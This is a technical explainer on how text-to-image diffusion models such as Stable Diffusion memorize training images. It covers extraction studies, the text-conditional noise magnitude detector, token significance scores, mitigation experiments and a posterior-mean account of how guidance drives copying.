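# Memorized training images in diffusion models: their internal signals and where they are stored

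## How a diffusion model generates an image, and what counts as a memorized one

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Given the same prompt and new starting noise, it normally produces a different picture each time. For a small number of prompts, however, it produces nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise, and that picture is in the training data. A *memorized image* is a training image that the model reproduces, wholly or in part, from some input. A *memorized prompt* is a prompt that makes the model reproduce a training image across different starting noises. Most research on what happens inside the network in these cases uses one model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was released openly in 2022.

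### From noise to image

The recipe goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent random number for every value in the image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ (1,000 in Ho and colleagues' experiments), and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. They calculated it by multiplying the values of $1-\beta$ for all steps so far, where $\beta$, the share of noise added at one step, rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. At step 1,000, the factor multiplying the image is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains. This half of the process involves no learning.

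Training teaches a network to undo the mixing. Each training step draws an image, a value of $t$ and a sample of noise at random, computes $x_t$, and feeds $x_t$ and $t$ to the network. The output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the *noise prediction*, the network's estimate of the noise in its input. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

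An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the image, because the mixing proportions are known. Solving the first formula for $x_0$ gives the *clean prediction*, the finished image that the noise prediction implies at step $t$:

$$\hat x_0^t = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

When $x_t$ is mostly noise, the model's prediction of the clean image is normally blurry, because many different images could lie under the noise and predicting their average minimizes the expected squared error.

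To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and mixes the clean prediction with slightly less noise at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0^t$$

This version, called DDIM, has no random term, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the image. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh noise at every step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran DDIM with 50 steps in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*.

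The noise prediction also has a reading in terms of probability. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give it as

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\approx-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

where $p$ is the probability density of noisy images at that noise level. The gradient on the right is the *score*. It points in the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest, so subtracting predicted noise amounts to climbing uphill in probability. The relation is approximate, and Ho and Salimans note that an unconstrained network need not output the exact gradient of any function at all.

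Stable Diffusion runs this whole process on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first train an autoencoder, which has an encoder that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that restores the image from it. In Stable Diffusion v1, a 512 × 512 colour image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer values. After the last diffusion step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Papers on memorization often still write $x_t$ for the noisy latent. A U-Net predicts the noise. Its first half reduces the grid to coarser resolutions, its second half restores the size, and shortcuts carry fine detail from the first half to the second.

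### How the prompt enters

A separate network encodes the text. According to the developers' model card, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and keeps the encoder's weights fixed. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and always outputs 77 embeddings of 768 numbers each. The first is for a start marker, followed by one for each token, one for an end marker, and padding to fill the remaining positions. A six-token prompt therefore leaves 70 positions after its last word. Each embedding can depend only on its own position and those before it, so the start embedding is the same for every prompt, while the *end and padding embeddings* can depend on the whole prompt.

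The U-Net reads these embeddings through cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(x_t)$ stands for the U-Net's current features, one vector per image position, and $\tau(y)$ for the 77 text embeddings. Each image position yields a query, and each text embedding yields a key and a value. The dot products of a query with the 77 keys are divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of each key, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The image position then receives the weighted average of the values. Every layer has its own three matrices $W$, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, places such layers at three resolution levels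 of the U-Net. Since the text embeddings do not change during generation, a prompt's keys and values are the same at every denoising step, while the queries change.

Reading the text this way makes the picture follow the prompt only loosely. Nearly every user therefore samples with *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. For v1.4, CompVis dropped the text 10% of the time over the final 225,000 training steps. At each sampling step the network then runs twice on the same noisy latent, once with the prompt embedding $e_p$ and once with the embedding of an empty prompt $e_\emptyset$, and the sampler uses

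$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big)$$

in place of the plain noise prediction. The difference in brackets is the *text-conditional noise prediction*. The number $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$, with $s=1+w$.) At $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers*, a guide to the most common software for running the model, gives a default of 7.5.

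If both predictions were exact, the bracket would equal $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the gradient of $\log p(\text{prompt}\mid x_t)$, so guidance pushes the latent towards images that make the prompt easier to guess. Ho and Salimans found that guidance improves individual samples but makes them less varied.

### How researchers found the copies

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, ran an early search for copying in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They prompted it with 9,000 random captions from LAION, the web-scraped collection of captioned images the model was trained on, and compared each output with 12 million training images. About 170 outputs (1.88%) had a close match, but none matched the image whose caption was the prompt. Some copied only an object or a background. Certain phrases triggered copying, and adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description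 made one particular sofa appear about 20% of the time. The model had trained on more than two billion images, so a search of 12 million will have missed copies.

That figure was measured with SSCD, which has become standard in the field. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues built it at Meta for content moderation and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). SSCD is a network that reduces an image to a short vector. It is trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its altered versions (cropped, blurred, recompressed, pasted into another picture) and dissimilar vectors for different images. The similarity of two images is the cosine between their vectors, which is at most 1. Somepalli and colleagues treated a score above 0.5 as a likely copy, at least of an object, and in a 2023 study they used 0.7 to pick out nearly identical images. A generated film poster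 that scores 0.82 against a training poster passes both thresholds, while one that scores 0.55 passes only the lower one. A high score does not always indicate a copy. The 2023 study found high values for images with simple textures, and *MONET* (2026), which describes a training set cleaned with SSCD, shows false matches between different images built on the same template.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023; usually cited as Carlini et al.) reported a stricter search. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images for each with Stable Diffusion v1.4, 175 million in all. Ordinary prompts give varied results, so they flagged a prompt when at least 10 of its 500 images were near-identical to one another. Plain pixel distance gave false matches between images that only shared a grey background,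 so they cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of corresponding tiles. Comparison with the training data confirmed 94 extracted images by pixel distance, and 109 once they added near-copies recognized by eye. More than half showed a recognizable person.

That is roughly one image per 3,200 prompts, from a pool chosen to favour copying. Nasr and colleagues extracted images at a higher rate from Imagen, a larger Google model whose developers had reported no problem with overfitting. They got 23 images from 1,000 prompts.

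The prompts in most later experiments come from Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. Webster noticed that for memorized prompts a single denoising step is enough. The first clean prediction already shows the training image in sharp detail, where other prompts give the usual blur. The attack therefore measures how much one step changes pure noise,

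$$\text{DCS}(c)=\|\sigma_1\epsilon-D(\sigma_1\epsilon,c)\|^2$$

where $D$ is the denoised output for caption $c$ and $\sigma_1$ the starting noise level. A high value marks a suspect. Webster scored the captions of the two million most duplicated images this way and kept the top 30,000. For these, one-step images from four different noises showed whether the same edges kept appearing in the same places. By Webster's estimate this takes about 2,000 times fewer network runs per caption than generating 500 full images.

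Webster sorted the confirmed copies into three types. In a *matching verbatim*, the output reproduces the image that the caption belonged to in the training data. In a *retrieval verbatim*, the output is an equally exact copy of an image that belonged to another caption, so finding that image takes a search through the whole dataset. Both count as *verbatim memorization*, near pixel-perfect reproduction of a whole training image. A *template verbatim*, more generally called *template memorization*, keeps the composition of a training image but varies something inside it. Typically, the original is a shop photograph of a furnished room that appears in the training data with dozens of carpet colours. Webster had to mask out the carpet to find the match.

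| Model | Training data deduplicated? | Matching | Retrieval | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| RealisticVision (fine-tuned from v1) | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

These are Webster's counts, and they do not work as rates. Webster attacked only the two Stable Diffusion versions directly and tried prompts found that way on the other models; for Midjourney, a commercial service, that meant entering about 100 by hand. Still, removing duplicates from the training data all but eliminated exact copies and left many templates. (Webster's text reports no exact copies at all for v2; the table has four.)

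Later researchers took a set of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion v1 from Webster's work. Wen and colleagues describe them as memorized prompts whose outputs have an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training image. But Webster's table lists only 153 confirmed copies for that model, so it is safer to call them "candidate prompts".

Duplication is the best-documented cause of memorization. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although their search favored such images because it started from duplicated ones, and Imagen reproduced three images that occurred only once. Captions matter about as much. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 copied images from clusters of at least 250 duplicates only where the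 captions within the cluster were also alike. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on small datasets. Copying was weakest when all images shared one caption and strongest when each had its own description. Random strings of tokens led to less copying than real descriptions, so a caption seems to work best as a retrieval key when it also fits the image. When they gave each duplicated image 20 different captions, more duplication led to less copying. Templates also fit this account, since few of them have exact duplicates but many have near-duplicates that differ in one region.

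### Scoring a detector, and two meanings of "local"

Researchers who study internal signals often try to tell memorized prompts from normal ones using a single number. Two measures describe how well this works. *AUC* (the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms) is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.9 means this happens in nine of ten pairs, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *TPR at 1% FPR*, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, is the share of memorized prompts detected when the threshold is set so that 1% of normal prompts trigger a false alarm. On the 500 memorized and 2,000 normal prompts that Wen and colleagues tested, a value of 0.8 would mean detecting 400 memorized prompts with 20 false alarms.

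The second measure is harder to do well on and closer to practical use. If one prompt in a thousand were memorized, a detector that caught every memorized prompt at 1% FPR would still raise about ten false alarms for each real case. The same measure is also used in membership inference, a different task that involves deciding whether a given image was in the training data. Nasr and colleagues report 71% at 1% FPR for that task, on small models trained on the CIFAR-10 image set.

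The word "local" has two unrelated senses in this literature. Sometimes it describes the image. Somepalli and colleagues wrote in 2022 of "local copying" where only the background came from a training image, and later papers speak of "local memorization". *Partial memorization* is a clearer name for this. Elsewhere, "local" describes the network. *Finding DoRI* (2025), for example, examines the hypothesis of *localized storage*, that memorization sits in a small, identifiable set of weights. In principle, either a partial or a perfect copy could depend on a few neurons or on weights throughout the network.

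## The size of the text-conditional noise prediction

The image a diffusion model generates normally depends heavily on the starting noise. Even different prompts, run from the same noise, often produce images with a similar layout and colour scheme. Wen and colleagues inferred that the prompt steers an ordinary generation rather weakly and that the noise determines much of the composition. A memorized prompt, however, produces the same image whatever the starting noise. The text is the only input these runs share, so it must be steering them all towards that image. Wen and colleagues' detector measures how strongly the text steers the generation.

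### From one prompt to one number

The measure is the length of the text-conditional noise prediction, averaged over the sampling steps:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the sampler takes (50 in these experiments), not the 1,000 noise levels used in training. The double bars denote Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

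One example is "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", the caption of a portrait that Stable Diffusion v1 reproduces. The text encoder turns the caption into 77 embeddings, and an empty prompt into another 77. The sampler draws a starting latent of 64 × 64 × 4 random numbers. The U-Net runs on this latent twice, once with each set of embeddings, and returns two noise predictions of the same size as the latent. The length of their difference is the value for the first step. The sampler then combines the two predictions by classifier-free guidance to produce a slightly cleaner latent, and the calculation repeats. The average of the values over 50 steps is $d$.

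Guidance already computes both predictions, so the measurement adds almost no computation. It also requires no training images, so someone without access to the dataset can use it. At the first step, the value depends only on the prompt and the starting noise. From the second step on, it also depends on the guidance scale, because guidance has already changed the latent.

A latent of pure noise has a length of about 128, the square root of the number of values in it (16,384). Wen and colleagues plot individual prompts on an axis that runs from 0 to 20, so even a strong text effect is small next to the noise. A difference of length 10 is about 8% of the length of the noise, but guidance at the default scale of 7.5 increases it to 75, which is more than half the length of the noise.

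To turn $d$ into a detector, one picks a threshold $\gamma$ and flags every prompt that scores above it. The published paper calls a prompt memorized when the metric falls "beneath" the threshold, but that must be a slip, since the argument, the plots and the results all have memorized prompts scoring higher. The operator of a model runs a batch of normal prompts and sets $\gamma$ so that an acceptable share of their scores, say 1%, exceeds it. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that the score does not translate into a probability that a given prompt is memorized.

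In *Understanding Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness in Probability Landscapes*, Jeon, Kim and No (2024) derive the large difference from a sharp peak in the learned probability around the memorized image.

### How well it separates the prompts

The test used Stable Diffusion v1 and compared the 500 candidate prompts from Webster's work with 2,000 others. These were drawn equally from LAION, COCO (a set of photographs with plain descriptive captions), Lexica.art (a site that collects prompts people wrote for Stable Diffusion) and a generator of random strings. Wen and colleagues assumed without checking that none of the 2,000 was memorized.

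For comparison, they ran the method from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023), which generates several images per prompt and measures their similarity. One version used pixel distances between image tiles, as in the original, and another used SSCD. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Score | Images per prompt | 1 step | 10 steps | All 50 steps |
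|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-conditional magnitude | 1 | 0.960 / 0.760 | 0.989 / 0.944 | 0.989 / 0.934 |
| Text-conditional magnitude | 4 | 0.990 / 0.912 | 0.998 / 0.982 | 0.996 / 0.978 |
| Text-conditional magnitude | 32 | 0.996 / 0.954 | 0.999 / 0.988 | 0.998 / 0.986 |
| Likeness in pixels | 4 | 0.520 / 0.012 | 0.652 / 0.225 | 0.659 / 0.288 |
| Likeness in pixels | 32 | 0.510 / 0.000 | 0.664 / 0.175 | 0.681 / 0.266 |
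| Likeness in SSCD | 4 | 0.537 / 0.019 | 0.405 / 0.005 | 0.878 / 0.525 |
| Likeness in SSCD | 32 | 0.506 / 0.000 | 0.370 / 0.000 | 0.940 / 0.530 |

With one image and one step, the detector catches 380 of the 500 candidates, raises 20 false alarms, and takes 0.2 seconds. With 32 images and ten steps, it catches 494. The best image comparison catches 265, but only after all 32 images are finished, which takes about 80 seconds on the same graphics card. It is useless before then. After ten steps the SSCD version does worse than guessing, and Wen and colleagues do not explain why.

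The timings are less reliable than the accuracies. The new metric supposedly takes only twice as long for 32 images as for four. The text also claims that the metric is faster than the image comparison at equal settings, but with four images and all 50 steps, the table lists 37 seconds for the metric and 10 for the image comparison. The metric saves time because it needs only one image and one step.

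In every row, averaging over all 50 steps does slightly worse than averaging over the first ten, so the late steps contribute nothing useful. This agrees with *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026), which later re-tested such metrics and reports that they fail at low noise.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Carlini and colleagues designed it to produce very few false matches from 500 images per prompt, far more than the 32 used here. Pixel distance is also suited to exact copies, and most of these 500 prompts produce looser ones. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, classify 112 of the prompts as verbatim cases and 388 as template cases.

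A bigger worry is how the 500 prompts were chosen. Webster looked for captions where a single denoising step changes pure noise unusually strongly, which amounts to looking for a large noise prediction at the first step. Wen and colleagues use a closely related score, except that they subtract the prediction for the empty prompt. A caption whose training image emerged only late in sampling would have had little chance of entering the test set, which makes the test easier for a detector that uses the first step.

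The labels are noisy too. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that some of the 500 prompts reproduce an image only from particular starting noises, some give badly degraded pictures, and some match a different training image from the intended one. The labels released with the prompts cover 86 matching, 30 retrieval and 219 template cases. (The paper gives the total as 345, but these add up to 335.) About a third of the prompts therefore have no confirmed type. A detector that flags 494 of 500 such prompts must be responding to something a little broader than reliable copying.

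### Why the memorized prompts form two humps

When Wen and colleagues plotted $d$ for all prompts, using four images per prompt and all 50 steps, the normal prompts formed one hump and the memorized prompts formed two. They attribute the lower of the two to template cases such as "Plattville Green Area Rug by Andover Mills", where the model reproduces only part of a training picture.

The formula makes this plausible because the squared length is a sum over all positions in the latent, and each position contributes according to how much the prompt changes the prediction there. In a verbatim copy, the prompt determines every region. In a template, the colour or pattern of the rug can vary, so the prompt should have less effect on the prediction there. If the effect is equally strong wherever it occurs but covers only half the latent, the length falls to $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 71%, of the value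 for a full copy. If it covers a tenth, the length falls to about 32%, which may well be within the normal range, so the metric may miss small partial copies.

### Which words carry the signal

Somepalli and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that certain phrases set off copying almost by themselves. Such a *trigger token* is a token in the prompt whose presence is largely responsible for the copying. Finding one by trial means generating images with different words left out, and a prompt of 12 tokens already has 66 pairs to try. Wen and colleagues get a ranking from the gradient instead. They treat the magnitude at one step as a function of the embeddings $e$:

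$$\mathcal L(x_t,e)=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

Now shift the embedding at position $i$ by a small vector $\delta$. To first order, the magnitude changes by

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L\cdot\delta$$

Among all shifts of a given small length $\eta$, the one that points against the gradient lowers the magnitude most, by $\eta\,\|\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L\|_2$. The length of the gradient therefore measures how easily a change at that position weakens the pull of the text. Averaged over the steps, it becomes the token's significance score:

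$$\text{SS}_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L(x_t,e)\big\|_2$$

One backward pass through the network per step gives the scores of all tokens together.

They illustrate the ranking with two prompts. In "A pair of mountain goats stand proudly, high in the Rocky Mountains." the two highest-scoring tokens are "goats" and the final full stop. Changing "goats" to "sheep" and deleting the full stop ends the copying. The model still reproduces the training image after a larger edit elsewhere, which removes "proudly, high" and changes the Rocky Mountains to the Blue Ridge Mountains. In "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai" the top two tokens are "Wave" and "Kanagawa". Replacing them with "Swell" and "Tokyo" ends the copying, but removing "Great" and the artist's name does not.

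The two pictures are persuasive but thin evidence, because there is no count of how often the method works over the 500 prompts. Three of the four effective changes also alter what the user is asking for, so it is unsurprising that a request for sheep stops producing a photograph of goats. It is also not obvious that a model asked for Hokusai's *Great Wave* should produce a different image. The full stop is more interesting because nobody would pick it out by reading the prompt, but it was never deleted on its own.

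Another limitation is that the method takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, after the text encoder has already mixed information from earlier words into later positions. Kim and No point out that a word can matter a great deal before encoding while its own embedding matters little afterwards. The score also describes only small changes to an embedding, so it may not predict the effect of swapping or deleting a word, which is a large change.

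### De-identification marks in chest X-ray captions

Medical data are a harder test for the token score. In *The Devil is in the Prompts*, Dutt (2025) applied both tools to RadEdit, a latent diffusion model that generates chest X-rays and uses a biomedical text encoder. Its training data include MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with captions taken from radiology reports. To protect patients, the publishers replaced identifying details with a row of underscores, so a caption may begin "AP chest compared to ___".

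Dutt computed $d$ for every unique caption. Most scores were modest, and a small number were far higher. Dutt called the captions in the top 1% "memorized prompts". In these captions, the row of underscores consistently had the highest token score. The row appears in 21,373 unique captions and carries no medical content. Dutt's explanation is that the model has learned a spurious link between this unusual token and particular images.

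Removing the marker hardly restored variety, although it should have done so if the marker were a trigger of the kind in the goat example. Dutt generated 50 images per prompt and measured the mean distance between them, which is low when the images are alike. The distance was 0.38 with the original caption and between 0.42 and 0.45 when the markers were replaced with random words or random numbers, or deleted. Dutt concludes that current mitigation methods are too weak and that the problem needs to be fixed during training.

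A simpler reading is that the marker raises the signal but the copying does not depend on it. The study cannot decide between the two readings, because it defines a memorized prompt by the score itself and never matches the generated X-rays to training images. It also does not report the mean distance for ordinary captions. Chest X-rays look much alike, so 0.45 might be far from normal variety or close to it. The study does show that a high token score does not guarantee that removing the token will help.

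### Lowering the magnitude on purpose

So far, the evidence shows only that a large magnitude accompanies copying. To test whether it contributes, Wen and colleagues lower the magnitude by adjusting the prompt embedding and see how the images change. An optimizer updates the embedding to reduce $\mathcal L$ at the first sampling step, while the network's weights stay fixed. It stops after at most ten updates, or earlier if the magnitude reaches a chosen target between 1 and 5, which keeps the embedding close to the original meaning. Lowering the magnitude at the first step also lowers it at later steps, so there is no need to optimize over the whole run.

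It may seem odd that ten small updates can do much. *Memorization Detection in Diffusion Models via Text Embedding Interpolation* offers a reason. The paper follows the prediction along a straight line from the empty-prompt embedding to the prompt embedding:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial e}\Big|_{e_\emptyset+u(e_p-e_\emptyset)}(e_p-e_\emptyset)\,du$$

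For memorized prompts, the prediction changes smoothly along most of the line, then jumps in a narrow stretch just before the prompt embedding. If the excess appears that close to the prompt embedding, moving a short distance away could remove most of it.

To create memorized images for this experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 LAION images, each repeated 200 times, mixed with 120,000 others. They did this five times with different images. Adjusting the embedding made the outputs less similar to the training images. Lower targets tended to reduce copying further, but also to make the outputs match the prompt less closely. At the same level of copying, the outputs matched the prompt better than those from the strongest earlier remedy, which inserts random tokens into the prompt.

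During training, they also left an image and its caption out of the current update if the magnitude for that pair exceeded a threshold between 2 and 6. This also reduced copying, and lengthened fine-tuning from about nine hours to ten. It shows that the magnitude can be used to identify pairs while the model is still memorizing them.

On images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 memorized in its original training, the embedding adjustment looks weaker. Kim and No ran it with a target of 3 on 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image. They measured SSCD against the output of the unaltered prompt, so an unchanged image would score 1. The average was 0.51, not much better than the 0.58 from random tokens. Scores also varied widely between starting noises for the same prompt (standard deviation 0.35), so the adjustment seems to work from some noises and fail from others. The average was 0.65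 on the full set of 500 candidates and 0.79 on MemBench, a collection of 3,000 memorized prompts. A lower target might have done better but made the images match the prompt less well. Averages like these need care, since *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) warns that mixing strongly and mildly memorized prompts can make a remedy look better than it is.

Adjusting the embedding changes both the magnitude and the direction of the text-conditional noise prediction, so even when the adjustment stops the copying, either change could be the cause. Joo and colleagues separated the two on Stable Diffusion v1.4 using a different intervention, which spreads and reweights the attention paid to the words of the prompt. At each step, they computed the text-conditional noise prediction with and without this intervention, then combined the magnitude of one with the direction of the other. They tested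 340 of the 500 candidate prompts.

| Direction | Length | Mean SSCD to the training image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.547 |
| Original | Edited | 0.499 |
| Edited | Original | 0.343 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.346 |

Changing only the length lowered the similarity by 0.048. Changing only the direction lowered it by 0.203, as much as the full edit. The magnitude therefore has a modest causal effect at the size of change this edit produces, although shrinking the difference to zero would remove the prompt's influence and the copy with it. Joo and colleagues tested their attention edit and not the embedding adjustment, so the proportions may differ for the adjustment. Still, a successful adjustment is weaker evidence about magnitude than it appears, because much of its effect could come from changing the prediction's direction.

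## How guidance draws sampling towards a memorized image

For a memorized prompt, the direction of the text-conditional noise prediction relates the average of all training images to one particular image. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) traces the effect of this direction on sampling, from pure noise to the finished copy.

### The clean prediction as a weighted average

Because training penalizes squared error, an ideal network would predict the average of all clean latents that could lie under the noise, each weighted by its probability given the noisy latent. This average is the *posterior mean*. If the possible clean latents are the training latents $x_1, x_2, \dots$, it comes to

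$$\hat x(x_t)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\;\propto\;p_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

with weights that sum to one. The exponential is large when $x_i$, scaled down as the noising formula prescribes, lies close to the noisy latent. The factor $p_i$ is the probability of that training latent before the noisy latent comes into it, and it depends on the prompt. With an empty prompt $p_i$ is tiny for every image, although the probabilities of duplicates add up. With a caption that accompanied only one image in training, nearly all the probability falls on that image.

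### The first step

At the first step the latent is pure noise and fits every training latent about equally badly, so without a prompt the weighted average is close to $\mu$, the mean of all training latents. With a memorized prompt, $p_i$ is already concentrated on one training latent, $x^*$, so the prediction can be $x^*$ before any denoising. The sharp one-step images that Webster used to find memorized prompts are predictions of this kind.

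Guidance combines the two predictions. With $g$ for the guidance scale (written $s$ in the earlier formula), the guided clean prediction is

$$\hat x_g=\hat x_\emptyset+g\,(\hat x_c-\hat x_\emptyset)\;\approx\;\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

where $\hat x_c$ is the clean prediction with the prompt and $\hat x_\emptyset$ the one without it. Take a single latent value with $\mu=0$ and $x^*=2$. At $g=7.5$ the guided prediction is 15, far beyond what a real image would contain. A normal prompt such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of training images, and their average stays near $\mu$. If that average is 0.3, the guided prediction is 2.25. Guidance multiplies both deviations by the same 7.5, but an average over one image deviates much further from $\mu$ than an average over thousands.

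The large text-conditional noise prediction follows from the same numbers. Rearranging the formula for the clean prediction gives

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)=-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;(\hat x_c-\hat x_\emptyset)$$

In Stable Diffusion v1, the square root is about 0.07 at the first step, so the difference is −0.14 for the memorized prompt and −0.02 for the normal one. A latent has 16,384 values, which Stable Diffusion scales to a typical spread of about 1. If $x^*$ differs from $\mu$ by about 1 in each value, the difference has a length of 0.07 × √16,384, or about 9. This is well within the range of 0 to 20 that Wen and colleagues used to plot their prompts.

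Whether the prompted prediction reaches $x^*$ depends on how well the network has learned the pair of image and caption. For a noised version of the training latent, the two kinds of error are tied together exactly:

$$\|\hat x_c-x^*\|^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\;\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)\|^2$$

The fraction is about 200 at the first noise level, so reproducing the image there requires an extremely accurate noise prediction. The input contains almost no information about the image, so the missing information can only come from the caption.

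### How the prompt reaches the unprompted branch

Kim and colleagues call the two network runs at each step the conditional and the unconditional branch. Only the first receives the prompt, but both receive the same latent, and guidance has shaped that latent at every earlier step. The sampler's update can be written as

$$x_{t-1}=\gamma_t\,x_t+\eta_t\,\hat x_g$$

with $\gamma_t$ just below 1 and $\eta_t$ small at first. In a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion v1, $\eta_t$ starts at about 0.01. The overshoot to 15 therefore moves the latent value by only about 0.15, and the normal prompt's 2.25 moves it by 0.02. Against noise with a spread of 1, nobody could detect a shift of 0.15 in a single value. But thousands of values shift towards $x^*$ together, and the exponential in the weights adds up the evidence from all of them. At the next step the unconditional branch receives something closer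 to a noisy $x^*$, and its average leans towards $x^*$ as well.

Kim and colleagues quantify this by comparing the guided update with one that starts from the same latent but uses only the unprompted prediction. The two updates produce latents that differ by $g\,\eta_t\,(\hat x_c-\hat x_\emptyset)$. The next unprompted prediction then changes by this difference times the network's sensitivity to its input, averaged along the line between the two latents. Wen and colleagues observed that lowering the text-conditional noise prediction at the first step also lowers it at later steps. This may be because a smaller prediction at the first step puts less of $x^*$ into the latent.

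The unprompted branch has to catch up before the end, or the copy fails. At the last step the finished latent misses the target by

$$x_0-x^*=(\hat x_c-x^*)+(g-1)(\hat x_c-\hat x_\emptyset)$$

Suppose the prompted prediction is exactly 2 and the unprompted one has only reached 1.9. Guidance multiplies the gap of 0.1 by 6.5 and adds it to the prompted prediction, which gives 2.65. The combined prediction equals $x^*$ only when both predictions have reached it.

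### Why agreement between the branches does not prove copying

A closing gap is not a reliable sign of copying. Kim and colleagues show why with a simplified case in which $x^*$ fits the noisy latent better than other images do, by the same amount in both branches. Suppose the prompt gives $x^*$ a prior probability of one half and the empty prompt gives it one in a million. The weight of $x^*$ in each average then depends on how much better it fits the current latent than other images do on average.

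| Fit of $x^*$ relative to other images | Weight with prompt | Weight without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times worse | 0.000001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times better | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000,000 times better | almost 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A copying run starts near the second row and moves down, so the gap first widens and then closes. The gap is just as small in the top row as at the end of the run, because there the latent fits other pictures and neither branch predicts $x^*$ any more. The table leaves out what the other images contribute to the two averages. In real runs those contributions can differ between the branches and add to the gap.

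### How well the account fits real networks

No real network computes exact posterior means. A network that did so for its finite training set would end every run on a training image, because the closest training latent gets all the weight as the noise decreases to zero. Stable Diffusion produces new images for most prompts, so its estimates must be far from exact, and the account can at best describe its behaviour around the few images it has memorized.

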